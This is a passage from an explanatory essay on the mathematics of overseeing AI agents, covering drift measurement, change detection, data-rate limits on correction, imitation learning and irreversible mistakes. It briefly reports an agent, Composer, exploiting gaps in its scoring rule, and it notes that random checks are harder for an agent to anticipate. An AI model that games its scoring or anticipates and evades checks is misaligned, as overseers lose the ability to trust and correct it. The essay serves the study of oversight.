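Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, tried to measure both sides of this balance. He proposes that "ethical entropy" grows unless alignment work counteracts it. To measure it, a classifier sorts a model's responses to a prompt into five kinds, such as helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, or wrongly refusing. The entropy S is the spread of the responses over these kinds, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Its rate of change is

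dS/dt = σ − γ,

where σ is the rate at which entropy arises and γ is the alignment work. For robust control, γ must exceed σ by a margin of 0.001 nats per step.

Fadli compared less-aligned and more-aligned versions of four model families. The less-aligned versions drifted at 0.012 to 0.013 nats per step and ended at 0.70 nats on average. The more-aligned versions stayed almost constant and ended at 0.12 nats. Fadli concludes that the alignment work amounts to 0.012 to 0.013 nats per step.

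These measurements give the proposal little support. Fadli calculated γ as σ minus the drift of the better-aligned model instead of measuring it separately, so any model that holds steady will appear to receive exactly as much work as it needs. Such a model will also fail the criterion, because under this calculation γ exceeds σ only while entropy is falling. All four better-aligned models fail it. The figures are also inconsistent. The entropy of five categories can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and a drift of 0.013 nats per step would reach that ceiling in about 124 steps, but the simulated runs lasted 1,000. For Claude and Gemini, whose untuned versions are not public, he used older models as stand-ins. Finally, entropy measures how varied the responses are, not how bad they are, so a model that gave misaligned help every time would score zero.

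The better-aligned versions do behave more consistently on these prompts. But their alignment training had finished before the test began, so the experiment can't show how much continuing correction a model needs.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

Policies often change all at once, and a single update can make an agent worse. The overseer has to notice the change before she can correct it. Since failures also occur by chance, she needs enough checks to tell whether the failure rate has really risen.

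Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. A monitor tracks a series of observations and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the usual aim as keeping the delay short while holding the average time between false alarms above some level γ. Gary Lorden put the problem in its classic form in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), with quality control in mind. He judged a monitor by its worst-case delay across all possible times of the change and all possible observations before it.

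The delay depends on how much evidence each check provides. If the agent fails with probability p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, a check after the change provides on average

K = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

nats of evidence. K is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two distributions. Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is about

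ln(γ) / K.

A simple procedure called CUSUM achieves this, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*. It keeps a running score that never drops below zero. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, it adds 0.69 for every failure and subtracts 0.01 for every success. The score tends to fall before the change and to climb by K per check after it. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln(γ), which is 11.5 for one false alarm per 100,000 checks.

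The table applies the formula to an assistant that makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which the employee checks 100 at random. At that rate, one false alarm per 100,000 checks means one false alarm in almost three years.

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Evidence per check (nats) | Checks until the alarm | Days | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 10,500 | 105 | 5,300 |
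| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,900 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 280 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 80 | less than 1 | 700 |

A small deterioration does more damage than a large one before anybody notices it. For small rises, the evidence per check shrinks with the square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many checks. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 590 checks to the 2,900.

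Dividing these counts by the number of decisions the employee checks each day gives the delay in days. If she checked ten a day, she would need four weeks to notice a rise to 5%, and the assistant would make about 11,000 extra mistakes in that time.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and here it overestimates the delay. With a threshold of ln(γ), CUSUM raises far fewer false alarms than the permitted one per 100,000 checks. Lowering the threshold until false alarms occur at that rate cuts the delay to roughly 1,200 checks for a rise to 2%, and to about 55 for a rise to 10%.

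This version of CUSUM also assumes that the employee knows in advance how large the rise will be. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that a monitor can detect any fixed rise in an average with a delay proportional to ln(γ). The constant of proportionality necessarily increases as the rise gets smaller.

Real monitors can fall far short of the ideal because their checks use only part of the evidence. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied Lorden's bound to detectors that watch a language model's output for the point where it starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the bound puts the minimum delay at about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. With the missed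 cases included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the shortfall came from the score the detector gave each token, which captured only about 22% of the available evidence.

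## When do errors grow faster than corrections can remove them?

When the refund policy changes, the assistant's error grows by the size of the change, however large the error already was. Other errors cause further errors. A model that trains on its own mistakes makes more of them, and a car that copies human drivers can stray to a part of the road where none of them drove, and then stray further. Engineers call a system *unstable* if small errors grow in this way. For the simplest unstable systems, control theory gives the exact amount of feedback needed to keep the error from growing without limit.

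Suppose the company's refund limit is $50 and the assistant's working limit differs from it. Every night the assistant trains on the refunds it approved that day, which multiplies the deviation by 1.1. If nobody intervenes, a deviation of $1 grows to almost $2 in a week and to $17 in a month. The employee can see the deviation, but she can correct it only by telling the training software whether the assistant's limit is too high or too low.

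### The data-rate theorem

Let a be the factor by which the deviation grows each night. The software knows only that the deviation lies in some range of width w, centred on zero. The employee's answer is one bit, and it halves the range. Training then stretches what is left by a factor of a. With R bits a night, the new width is aw/2ᴿ, which is smaller than w only if

R > log₂ a.

This is the *data-rate theorem* in its simplest form, and log₂ a is the system's *expansion rate*.

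No cleverer scheme can get by with less, and a counting argument proves it. After t nights the software has received Rt bits, so it can have carried out at most 2ᴿᵗ different series of adjustments. An adjustment moves the limit up or down, but it doesn't bring two possible deviations closer together. Two starting points that receive the same adjustments therefore end up aᵗ times as far apart as they began. If every outcome is to fit into a range of width W, each series of adjustments can serve only a stretch of starting points W/aᵗ wide. The 2ᴿᵗ stretches have to cover the original range, so

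W ≥ w(a/2ᴿ)ᵗ.

When R is below log₂ a, the right-hand side grows without limit. (Cyberneticists know a relative of this argument as the law of requisite variety.)

For a = 1.1, the expansion rate is 0.14 bits a night, so the employee needs to answer only every seventh night. In seven nights the deviation grows by a factor of 1.95, which one halving cancels. An eighth night would bring the growth to a factor of 2.14, which is more than one halving can cancel.

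The theorem says when the error stays bounded, but the bound can be very loose. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, work out the case in which a random shock of at most B also hits the system at every step. With one "high or low" answer per step, the largest possible deviation C changes to (a/2)C + B, and it settles at

B / (1 − a/2).

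No scheme that uses one bit per step can guarantee less. The table repeats the calculation for less frequent answers, with a = 1.1 and shocks of up to ten cents a night.

| One answer every | Bits per night | Largest lasting deviation |
|---|---|---|
| night | 1 | $0.22 |
| 3 nights | 0.33 | $0.99 |
| 6 nights | 0.17 | $6.80 |
| 7 nights | 0.14 | $37 |
| 8 nights | 0.125 | grows without limit |

An employee who answers once a week is just above the hard threshold, but the assistant's limit could still be anywhere from $13 to $87. Unless she is very tolerant, her tolerance threshold is much higher than the hard one.

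Real shocks can also be larger than anybody planned for. Girish Nair and Robin Evans showed that a fixed scheme then eventually fails, because one large shock carries the system outside the range that the messages can represent. Kostina and colleagues solve this by occasionally using a bit to test whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the software widens the range exponentially until it finds the deviation again. They prove that one bit per step is enough for any a below 2, even with some bits used for this test. Nair and Evans had already shown that log₂ a bits per step are enough on average if the number of bits can vary between steps.

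### Many ways to drift

A model can go wrong in many respects at once. In a linear system, each independent direction of drift has its own growth factor, called an *eigenvalue* and written λ. The general theorem adds up the expansion rates of all the directions that grow:

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, over all i with |λᵢ| ≥ 1.

If one deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 a day, another by 1.5, and another shrinks by a factor of 0.8, the system needs 0.14 + 0.58 = 0.72 bits a day. The shrinking deviation needs no bits, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for the other two.

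The sum can be large even when the error in each direction grows slowly. If the assistant's error grew by 10% a day in each of 728 independent directions, the employee's 100 yes-or-no verdicts a day would not be enough to correct it, however well she chose her questions.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the theorem to work on systems without noise by Wing Shing Wong and Roger Brockett, and by John Baillieul. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, among others, proved more general versions. Nair and Evans extended it to noisy systems, as did Anant Sahai and Mitter.

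All of this work assumed that somebody had already measured the system perfectly and that the bottleneck was the message to the controller. An overseer often has the opposite problem, since she can write as much as she likes but can't see exactly how far the agent has strayed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, prove that the same minimum applies to what she observes. Let hₜ be her uncertainty about the deviation before observation t, measured in bits, and Iₜ the information that the observation provides. For a single direction of drift,

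hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + log₂ a − Iₜ.

If the error stays bounded, h can't rise forever, so the observations must provide at least log₂ a bits on average. Random shocks only add uncertainty, so the minimum still holds when they occur.

Meeting the minimum may not be enough. Suppose the employee has narrowed the deviation down to within a cent of either +$5 or −$5. Measured in bits, she has little left to learn, but any single guess will be off by about $5 on average. If further observations narrow each possibility without helping her choose between them, she gains information but her error doesn't fall. Li and colleagues measure the rate of this wasted information by how fast her beliefs depart from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. They prove that, without random shocks and under some conditions on the spread of her beliefs, the error shrinks to zero if the information rate exceeds the expansion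 rate plus this extra rate. The extra rate is zero for linear observations with Gaussian noise.

They also give a test for when control is impossible. An observation with Gaussian noise carries at most ½ log₂(S/N) bits, where N is the noise variance and S is the variance of the observation given everything seen before. At a = 1.1, S must be at least 1.21 times N. If observations can be any size, even very noisy ones eventually pass the test, because a large enough deviation stands out from the noise. A rating scale with a fixed top and bottom can fail it, because the scale can't show that something already rated "very bad" has become worse. On a scale from −1 to 1, with a still at 1.1, noise with a standard deviation above about 2.2 makes control impossible.

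### When checks arrive at random

Now suppose that every check reveals the deviation completely, but a check happens each night only with probability p. Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues studied this problem in 2004 for sensors that send readings over an unreliable network. They found a *critical observation probability* below which the mean squared error grows without limit.

Its value follows from how long the gaps between checks can be. The chance of missing j checks in a row is (1 − p)ʲ, and by then the squared error has grown by a factor of a²ʲ. The average therefore contains the sum of [a²(1 − p)]ʲ over all j, which is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than one, or

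p > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.1, checks have to happen on more than 17% of nights.

Censi (2009) points out in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* that this figure depends on squaring the error. The mean absolute error grows by a factor of a, instead of a², with each missed step, so it stays finite whenever p > 1 − 1/a, which is only 9% here. With checks on 12% of nights, the mean absolute error is finite but the mean squared error is infinite. By the same argument, an overseer who cares most about rare, very large errors, and so averages the cube of the absolute error, needs checks on more than 25% of nights to keep that average finite.

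The typical error does not change abruptly at any of these figures. Censi notes that the error has a stable long-run distribution whenever p is above zero. With checks on 5% of nights, the last check was at most 13 nights ago more than half the time, and an error left over from it has grown by a factor of 3.5 at most. The average error is infinite because of rare long gaps between checks. On about 0.6% of nights, the last check was at least 100 nights ago, and the error has grown by a factor of about 14,000 or more.

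Checking on a fixed schedule limits how large the error can get. If the employee checks every tenth night without fail, shocks of up to ten cents a night can never build up to an error of more than $1.59. Random checks at the same average rate leave the mean squared error infinite. So an overseer of an unstable system has a reason to check at regular intervals, although random checks are harder for an agent to anticipate.

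Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, prove that for most linear systems the critical probability depends only on how fast the fastest-growing direction grows, and not on the size of the noise. An assistant whose deviations grow by 10% a day in 728 directions still needs checks on only 17% of nights, provided each check reveals every deviation. The data-rate theorem, by contrast, counts every direction, because each one adds to the length of the message.

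The exceptions are systems in which a single check isn't enough to distinguish two deviations that grow equally fast. Suppose two deviations both grow by 10% a night, one of them also changes sign every night, and a check shows only their sum. Checks on even nights all show the same combination of the two, so the employee also needs a check on an odd night to separate them. By Mo and Sinopoli's formula, the critical probability in this case is 32%.

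### Late corrections

Even a perfect correction does nothing about shocks that arrive while it is on its way. Each of those shocks also grows by a factor of a for every step of delay. If a correction takes effect d nights late, the deviation can reach

B(1 + a + a² + … + aᵈ) = B(aᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(a − 1),

however much the employee sees. With a = 1.1 and shocks of ten cents, the lowest error she can guarantee is ten cents without delay, $1.14 with a delay of a week and about $18 with a delay of 30 nights. If the shocks merely added up, without growing, the figure for 30 nights would be $3.10.

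A constant delay raises this minimum error but not the hard threshold. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to constant delays without increasing the number of bits, but the controller has to keep track of corrections that haven't yet taken effect.

A controller without that memory can turn a good correction into a harmful one. Suppose the software subtracts 1.1 times the latest deviation it has seen. This removes the deviation completely if the reading is current, but if the reading is one day old, the software keeps correcting an error it has already removed. The limit then swings above and below $50 in a cycle of about six days, and the swings grow by a third with each cycle.

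### When errors fade by themselves

If a is below one, each deviation shrinks without correction. The effects of old shocks fade as new ones arrive, so the deviation never exceeds B/(1 − a) in the long run. For a = 0.9 and shocks of ten cents, that limit is $1.00 without correction. One "high or low" answer a night lowers it to 18 cents, and one a week lowers it to 69 cents. The expansion rate and the critical observation probability are both zero, so the employee needs corrections only for accuracy.

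The alignment equation in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a system of this kind. Luo and Ding's random walk is the borderline case, a = 1, in which shocks neither grow nor fade.

Whether an overseer faces a hard threshold depends on whether *a* is above or below one. Engineers can calculate the value of *a* for a bridge or an aircraft.

### Does control theory apply to AI alignment?

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. It argues that much of that research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalize or compare. With control theory, researchers must explicitly model how a system changes, and can then prove that the system stays within limits under a stated range of disturbances.

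Large language models may be too poorly understood for anyone to write such a model down. But Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out in *Controllable AI* that engineers never had a complete description of a jet engine either, and instead measured and corrected a few quantities that mattered. In one example, a simple sensor measures sentiment from the internal activity of the language model Llama-3-8B. Whenever the reading leaves an allowed range, a controller makes the smallest change that brings it back. This made the text less negative without making it less natural.

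Sentiment is easier to measure than what people ultimately want. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the reward model used in training as an imperfect sensor, which can go out of date or give high scores to the wrong behaviour. A common safeguard penalises the model being trained for moving far from an earlier version of itself. This limits how far it strays but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

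They also tested whether corrections can change a model's behaviour at all, which the data-rate theorem assumes. They tried to steer the formality of Gemma3-4B's writing through feedback in conversation. After five turns, they could reliably reach barely half the range of formality. If an overseer's corrections can't produce the behaviour she wants, more information about the model's errors would not help her.

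Perrier's replies to objections are fair reasons to try control methods, but they leave the growth factor unknown. To the objection that models have billions of parameters and behave nonlinearly, Perrier answers that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. To the objection that a precisely stated objective can lead a model to exploit its loopholes, Perrier answers that every method that optimizes a stated objective has this problem. In Perrier's toy example, the model's weights after a training step equal the old weights minus a correction plus some noise. Every eigenvalue is therefore one, so the expansion rate is zero by assumption.

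Researchers could measure the expansion rate of a model's values by letting two slightly different copies keep learning without correction and checking whether the difference grows. The copies might differ, for example, in how readily they deceive users. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have measured how differences grow or shrink while a model with fixed weights generates text, but that is a separate process. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes between how a signal passes through a model's layers, how the model generates text and how its weights change in training, each of which has its own dynamics. Training is particularly hard to describe because its data and settings change along the way. A model that trains on its own text connects generation to training, so stability in one doesn't guarantee stability in the other.

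Measurements on fixed models give mixed results. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, Horváth (2026) had nine language models continue 1,000 different prompts and tracked the distance between their internal representations of different texts. The distances shrank at first and then levelled off. The fitted growth factors were below one (averaging about 0.3 for Qwen2.5-3B), and the lasting distance followed the formula for a stable system. But Horváth warns that the fit mostly reflects the level at which the distances settle, so the growth factor is a poor guide to how fast a difference shrinks.

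In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which the user's later requests conflicted with the original instructions. They measured how far a model's word predictions departed from those of GPT-4.1 and concluded that this drift settles at a stable level. Their fits are weak evidence for that conclusion. An eight-turn task has only seven turn-to-turn changes. Four of the six fitted growth factors lie between −0.25 and 0.04, and unrelated random numbers would also give a factor near zero. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of its instructions, the factor is −1.44, which, taken literally, means growing oscillations. The reminders lowered the estimated level of drift for that model but raised it slightly for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Dongre and colleagues distinguish this drift, which they treat as a loss of context, from a change in a model's values, which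 they did not study.

Errors grew in other experiments. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examines a loop in which a model receives an average of its possible next words as its next input. In some settings, small differences grow on average from one step to the next. *Chaos in reason* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning. It finds that a small disturbance stays hidden, and may even shrink, while the disturbed and undisturbed runs choose the same words. Once they choose different words, the runs separate rapidly. A single growth factor can't describe such a system, because errors shrink in some states and grow in others.

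The main difficulty with nonlinear systems is that holding the system near a point, keeping it within a region and recovering from arbitrarily large shocks are fundamentally different problems. In a linear system, as Kawan and Yüksel explain, the same formula covers all three. In a nonlinear one, a linear approximation works well only for staying near a point. If somebody measured the growth factor of a model's values, we could work out how much correction keeps a small deviation small, but the measurement might not help at all with bringing the model back from a large one.

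*Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives a more practical method for systems in which AI agents delegate work to one another. The operator records outcomes before and after correction at every handover, estimates drift from recent records, and checks whether there is enough capacity for correction before giving the agents more autonomy. The paper derives a capacity threshold, but only for agents that don't adapt to the corrector and a corrector that catches a fixed share of errors. Composer would not meet the first condition, because it learned to exploit gaps in its scoring rule.

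## Must corrections come from situations the agent itself gets into?

Suppose the employee wants the office assistant to plan business trips, which take 100 steps each. The simplest way to teach it is *behaviour cloning*, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert, here the employee, to predict what she would do next. But the employee never books a hotel for the wrong week, so her recordings don't show what to do after that mistake. An assistant that makes the mistake once may then book the transfers and the restaurant for the wrong week too.

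She could instead let the assistant plan trips and tell it what she would have done in the situations it got into. This takes more effort than recording her own work. Since 2010, researchers have been working out when the extra effort is necessary.

### How one slip becomes many

Let ε be the share of steps on which the assistant would act differently from the employee, measured on her recordings. Over T steps, its chance of slipping at least once is at most Tε, and after a slip it may get every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

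Tε × T = T²ε,

as Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes per trip. If the employee put the assistant back on course after every slip, it would make only 0.1.

Some agents do perform this badly. If all the assistant's slips happen on the first step, one trip in ten starts wrong, and if those trips stay wrong for all 100 steps, the average is 10 mistakes per trip. If slips are equally likely at every step, the average is 4.9.

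Even copying can go wrong in this way. Suppose an agent has to keep repeating the last symbol it wrote, either 0 or 1, and at each step writes the other one by mistake with probability 0.001. After a slip, it repeats the wrong symbol until the next slip. By Matti Kääriäinen's formula, it gets 4.7 symbols wrong on average in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong symbols.

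### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects corrections where the agent goes:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent trains on the recordings.
2. The agent performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each situation the agent reached.
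4. The agent adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the version that does best in a final test.

The expert can also take over some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor agent gets into situations that a better one never will. Ross and colleagues often got the best results without this help.

To see what DAgger gains, imagine handing control to the assistant one step at a time. The employee plans one trip alone. On the next, the assistant takes the first step and she does the rest, then it takes the first two, and so on up to all 100. Each trip differs from the one before in a single step, which the assistant takes in a situation it reached by itself. Suppose it errs in such situations with an average probability of ε, and a wrong step costs at most u if she takes over immediately afterwards. Then the differences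 add up to at most

uTε.

For u = 1, the bound is 0.1 mistakes per trip, compared with 10 for cloning. If a mistake takes five steps to correct, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. If a mistake ruins the whole trip, u is 100 and the bound is 10, the same as for cloning.

The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε now refers to error in the agent's own situations, where a low error may be harder to achieve. DAgger can also require many answers. The original guarantee for a finite amount of data requires on the order of T² runs. For T = 100, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 runs with 100 answers each, or a million answers. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might reduce this to the order of T runs, or 10,000 answers.

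### When recordings are enough

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved a guarantee for cloning that doesn't depend on the length of the task (described in Li and Zhang, 2024, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*).

The argument is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the assistant considers B rules, one of which is the employee's. A rule that departs from her behaviour at some point in a share p of trips fits n recorded trips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the recordings departs from hers on at most a share

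ln(B/δ) / n

of trips. For a million rules and 99% confidence, 1,842 recorded trips bring this down to 1%, whether a trip takes ten steps or 1,000. On the other 99%, the assistant never leaves her path, so it doesn't need to know how to get back.

The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The expert's rule is one that the agent can learn.
- The agent trains on the *log loss*, which penalizes it by −log p when it gave probability p to the expert's action.
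- The total reward for a run has a ceiling R that doesn't grow with the length of the run.
- The agent uses the same rule throughout. If it could choose a separate rule for each step, log B would grow in proportion to T.

The expected loss is then at most on the order of R log(B)/n. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a bound on the order of R√(log(B)/n) for an expert that sometimes acts at random.

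The older bound still holds. It takes the error per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues counted recorded runs, and a longer run contains more steps to learn from. If every mistake adds the same loss, so that R = T, the total loss still grows with T² for a fixed number of recorded *steps*. They proved that, when data is measured in runs, no interactive method can do better than cloning in general.

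Li and Zhang count single answers instead. Their agent asks about one randomly chosen situation in each run and updates immediately. After N answers, its loss is at most

uT(ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N.

To reach 0.1 mistakes per trip, with a million rules, 99% confidence and u = 1, the assistant needs about 23,000 answers. The guarantee for cloning requires about 18,400 recorded trips, or 1.8 million recorded steps. Answering a request takes the employee more effort than recording a step, but asking has the better guarantee unless an answer takes about 80 times as much effort. If a slip loses 50 steps instead of one, the break-even point falls to 1.6 times. In tests on simulated robots, Li and Zhang's agent matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

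They also give an example in which combining the two works far better than either alone. An agent drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally it moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area. The expert never enters the rest area, so her recordings don't show the way out, and a cloned agent gets stuck there. An agent that learns only by asking keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the road. Recordings that cover the cliff edge, plus a handful of questions, are enough to match the expert. In a simulation with 1,000 situations on the slope, cloning still performed poorly after the recordings had covered 80% of them, because it lacked one answer about the rest area.

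### Experts who slip, and experts who are hard to copy

Cloning also fails when the expert slips at random and the agent is supposed to outperform her. If she slips on 5% of steps, only one recording in 169 gets through 100 steps without a slip. At 20%, about one in five billion does, so the recordings contain almost nothing about the later steps of a flawless run. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task.

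If the agent acts and the expert only comments, the expert's mistakes don't take the agent off course, and later answers can outweigh the wrong ones. The number of runs needed then grows at most with the square of their length, provided the agent knows how the mistakes are distributed. In experiments on adding numbers and on school maths problems, Sriraman and colleagues had a teacher model comment on a student model's own output. When the teacher was noisy, this worked much better than training the student on the teacher's output. When the teacher was reliable, the two methods worked about equally well.

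An agent may also be too simple to copy the expert. She may choose between equally good actions in a complicated way, which the agent can't reproduce and doesn't need to. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that the agent can still match her results if it can represent how good each action would be if she took over afterwards, and can ask her questions during its own runs. Recordings alone are not enough in general. Their bound on the number of questions grows with at least the fifth power of T, which is ten billion for T = 100, so it is too large to be useful for planning. In simulations, their method had its largest advantage when the agent's network was much smaller than the expert's.

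### Small errors in continuous actions

The 2024 guarantee assumes that the agent can copy most runs exactly, which is impossible when actions are continuous. An agent can learn to steer within a hundredth of a degree of the expert, but it will practically never choose the same angle. Every run contains small errors, and the result depends on whether they grow.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitating agent's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even in a stable system with a simple expert. In the paper's example, deviations die out whether the expert acts or nobody does. Yet an agent that learns from recordings of the expert can have an error on the order of 1.05ᵀ times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. For T = 100, that factor is about 130.

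The agent faces one of two systems and can't tell from the recordings which one it is. Copying the expert also cancels the effect that made deviations die out by themselves, so the agent has to respond to them in a way the recordings never show. In one version of the example, a response of strength *a* multiplies a deviation at every step by 1.5 + *a* in the first system and by *a* − 0.875 in the second. An expert who knows her system removes the deviation at once by using −1.5 in the first or 0.875 in the second. The agent has to use one value for both. The best compromise is −0.3125, but deviations still grow by about 19% per step in either system.

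This result applies to agents that respond smoothly, ignore the past and have the same amount of randomness everywhere. More complicated agents can avoid the problem in this example, such as by committing to several actions at a time so that the system's own stability has time to take effect. In the simulations, purely random actions eventually did better than every learned agent.

If the system is unstable without the expert, more complicated agents don't help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any method limited to recordings can face an error that doubles at every step. Up to a constant, an error of one in a million then reaches the scale of the whole task in 20 steps. (The proof needs a system with many dimensions, about 43 for T = 100.)

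Rounding actions to a fixed set of values makes exact copying possible again but adds rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that, even under a stability condition, the resulting loss is in general at least on the order of T times the sum of the learning error and the rounding error.

Cloning can still work if the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out. If random disturbances keep pushing her slightly off her usual path, the recordings show how she gets back. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a cloned agent's error then grows only in proportion to T, even if the system would be unstable without her. The result requires that the recordings vary smoothly in every direction at every step after the start, and that the agent's error on them is small. Some roboticists add noise to the expert's controls to produce such recordings. So corrections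 don't have to come from the agent's own runs, as long as they cover the places where it will stray.

### Asking only when unsure

In DAgger, the agent asks the expert about every situation it reaches, although many of the answers only confirm what it already knows. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), the agent asks only when the models that fit the answers so far differ on which action is best.

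Let m be the expert's *margin*, the probability of her preferred action minus that of the next most likely one. If the margin is never smaller than m, the number of questions in the basic version of the method is at most on the order of

E ln(B) / m²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. B is the number of models, and E is their *eluder dimension*, a close relative of the star number. For a million models, E = 10 and m = 0.5, this gives about 550 questions before constants, and the figure hardly changes if the agent makes a thousand times as many decisions. For an expert who chooses between two actions and is wrong with probability h, the margin is 1 − 2h, so the division by m² is the same cost of wrong answers that active learning has to pay.

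An agent may have to ask every time it meets a case on which the expert is nearly undecided. For imitation learning, Sekhari and colleagues show that the bound on the number of questions depends only on the cases of this kind that an error-free expert would meet, regardless of where the agent goes. In a test on balancing a pole on a moving cart, their agent did as well as one that always asked, with far fewer questions.

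Roboticists use rougher rules. ThriftyDAgger, described in *Physical AI* (2026), requests help when several versions of the agent disagree or when the agent estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. In *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a person demonstrates the task once, a simpler imitation method then supplies most of the corrections, and the person steps in only when the task is close to failing. *DISEIL* (2026) groups failures by type and chooses which type the expert's next demonstration should address.

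An agent that asks only when it is unsure gets no correction when it is confidently wrong. The versions of the agent in ThriftyDAgger, for example, don't disagree about a mistake they all share. Sekhari and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that one of the agent's models is right.

### How much good placing can save

In the trip-planning example, one answer about a situation the assistant itself got into replaces about 80 recorded steps. The reduction is that large because the employee can undo a slip in one step, and it disappears as slips become harder to undo. When the expert is noisy or the system is unstable, well-placed corrections can achieve results that would otherwise take an impractical number of ordinary recordings, if recordings could achieve them at all.

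The number of corrections still matters. At 100 answers a day, the employee would need almost eight months to give the assistant 23,000 answers. Asking selectively could shorten this, but telling a million rules apart takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers, however well the assistant chooses its questions. And with DAgger, the agent gets a correction for a mistake only after making it, so the method is a poor choice when nobody can undo the damage.

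## How much help does an agent need where mistakes cannot be undone?

Suppose the office assistant also clears out old customer records, and the company keeps no backups. If the assistant deletes a record that a court later orders the company to produce, no correction will bring it back.

Ordinary learning guarantees offer little protection when mistakes cannot be undone. They limit an agent's *regret*, the gap between its results and those of a better policy (a rule for choosing actions), and usually ensure only that the average regret per decision approaches zero. An assistant that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million decisions and 10,000 in its first hundred million satisfies such a guarantee, because its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. But if each mistake has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing irreparable harm, the chance that the assistant has avoided such harm falls from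 37% to 0.005%.

Trial and error can't safely show the agent which actions to avoid. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to what the paper calls a *trap*, a state in which the agent never gets any reward again. In a second environment the two actions swap roles, and an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess which action is safe. Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that somebody resets the environment after each attempt. Algorithms designed under these assumptions explore so widely that they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

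In the theory, the agent has an overseer, called a *mentor*. The agent may ask her about a case before it acts, and she shows it what she would do, so it doesn't have to guess.

### The chance of getting through

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, large or small. At each step the agent sees a case and either acts or asks. Its *payoff*, μ, is the chance that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

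μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Payoffs of 99.99% on each of 10,000 steps multiply to about 37%. Regret in this model is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero.

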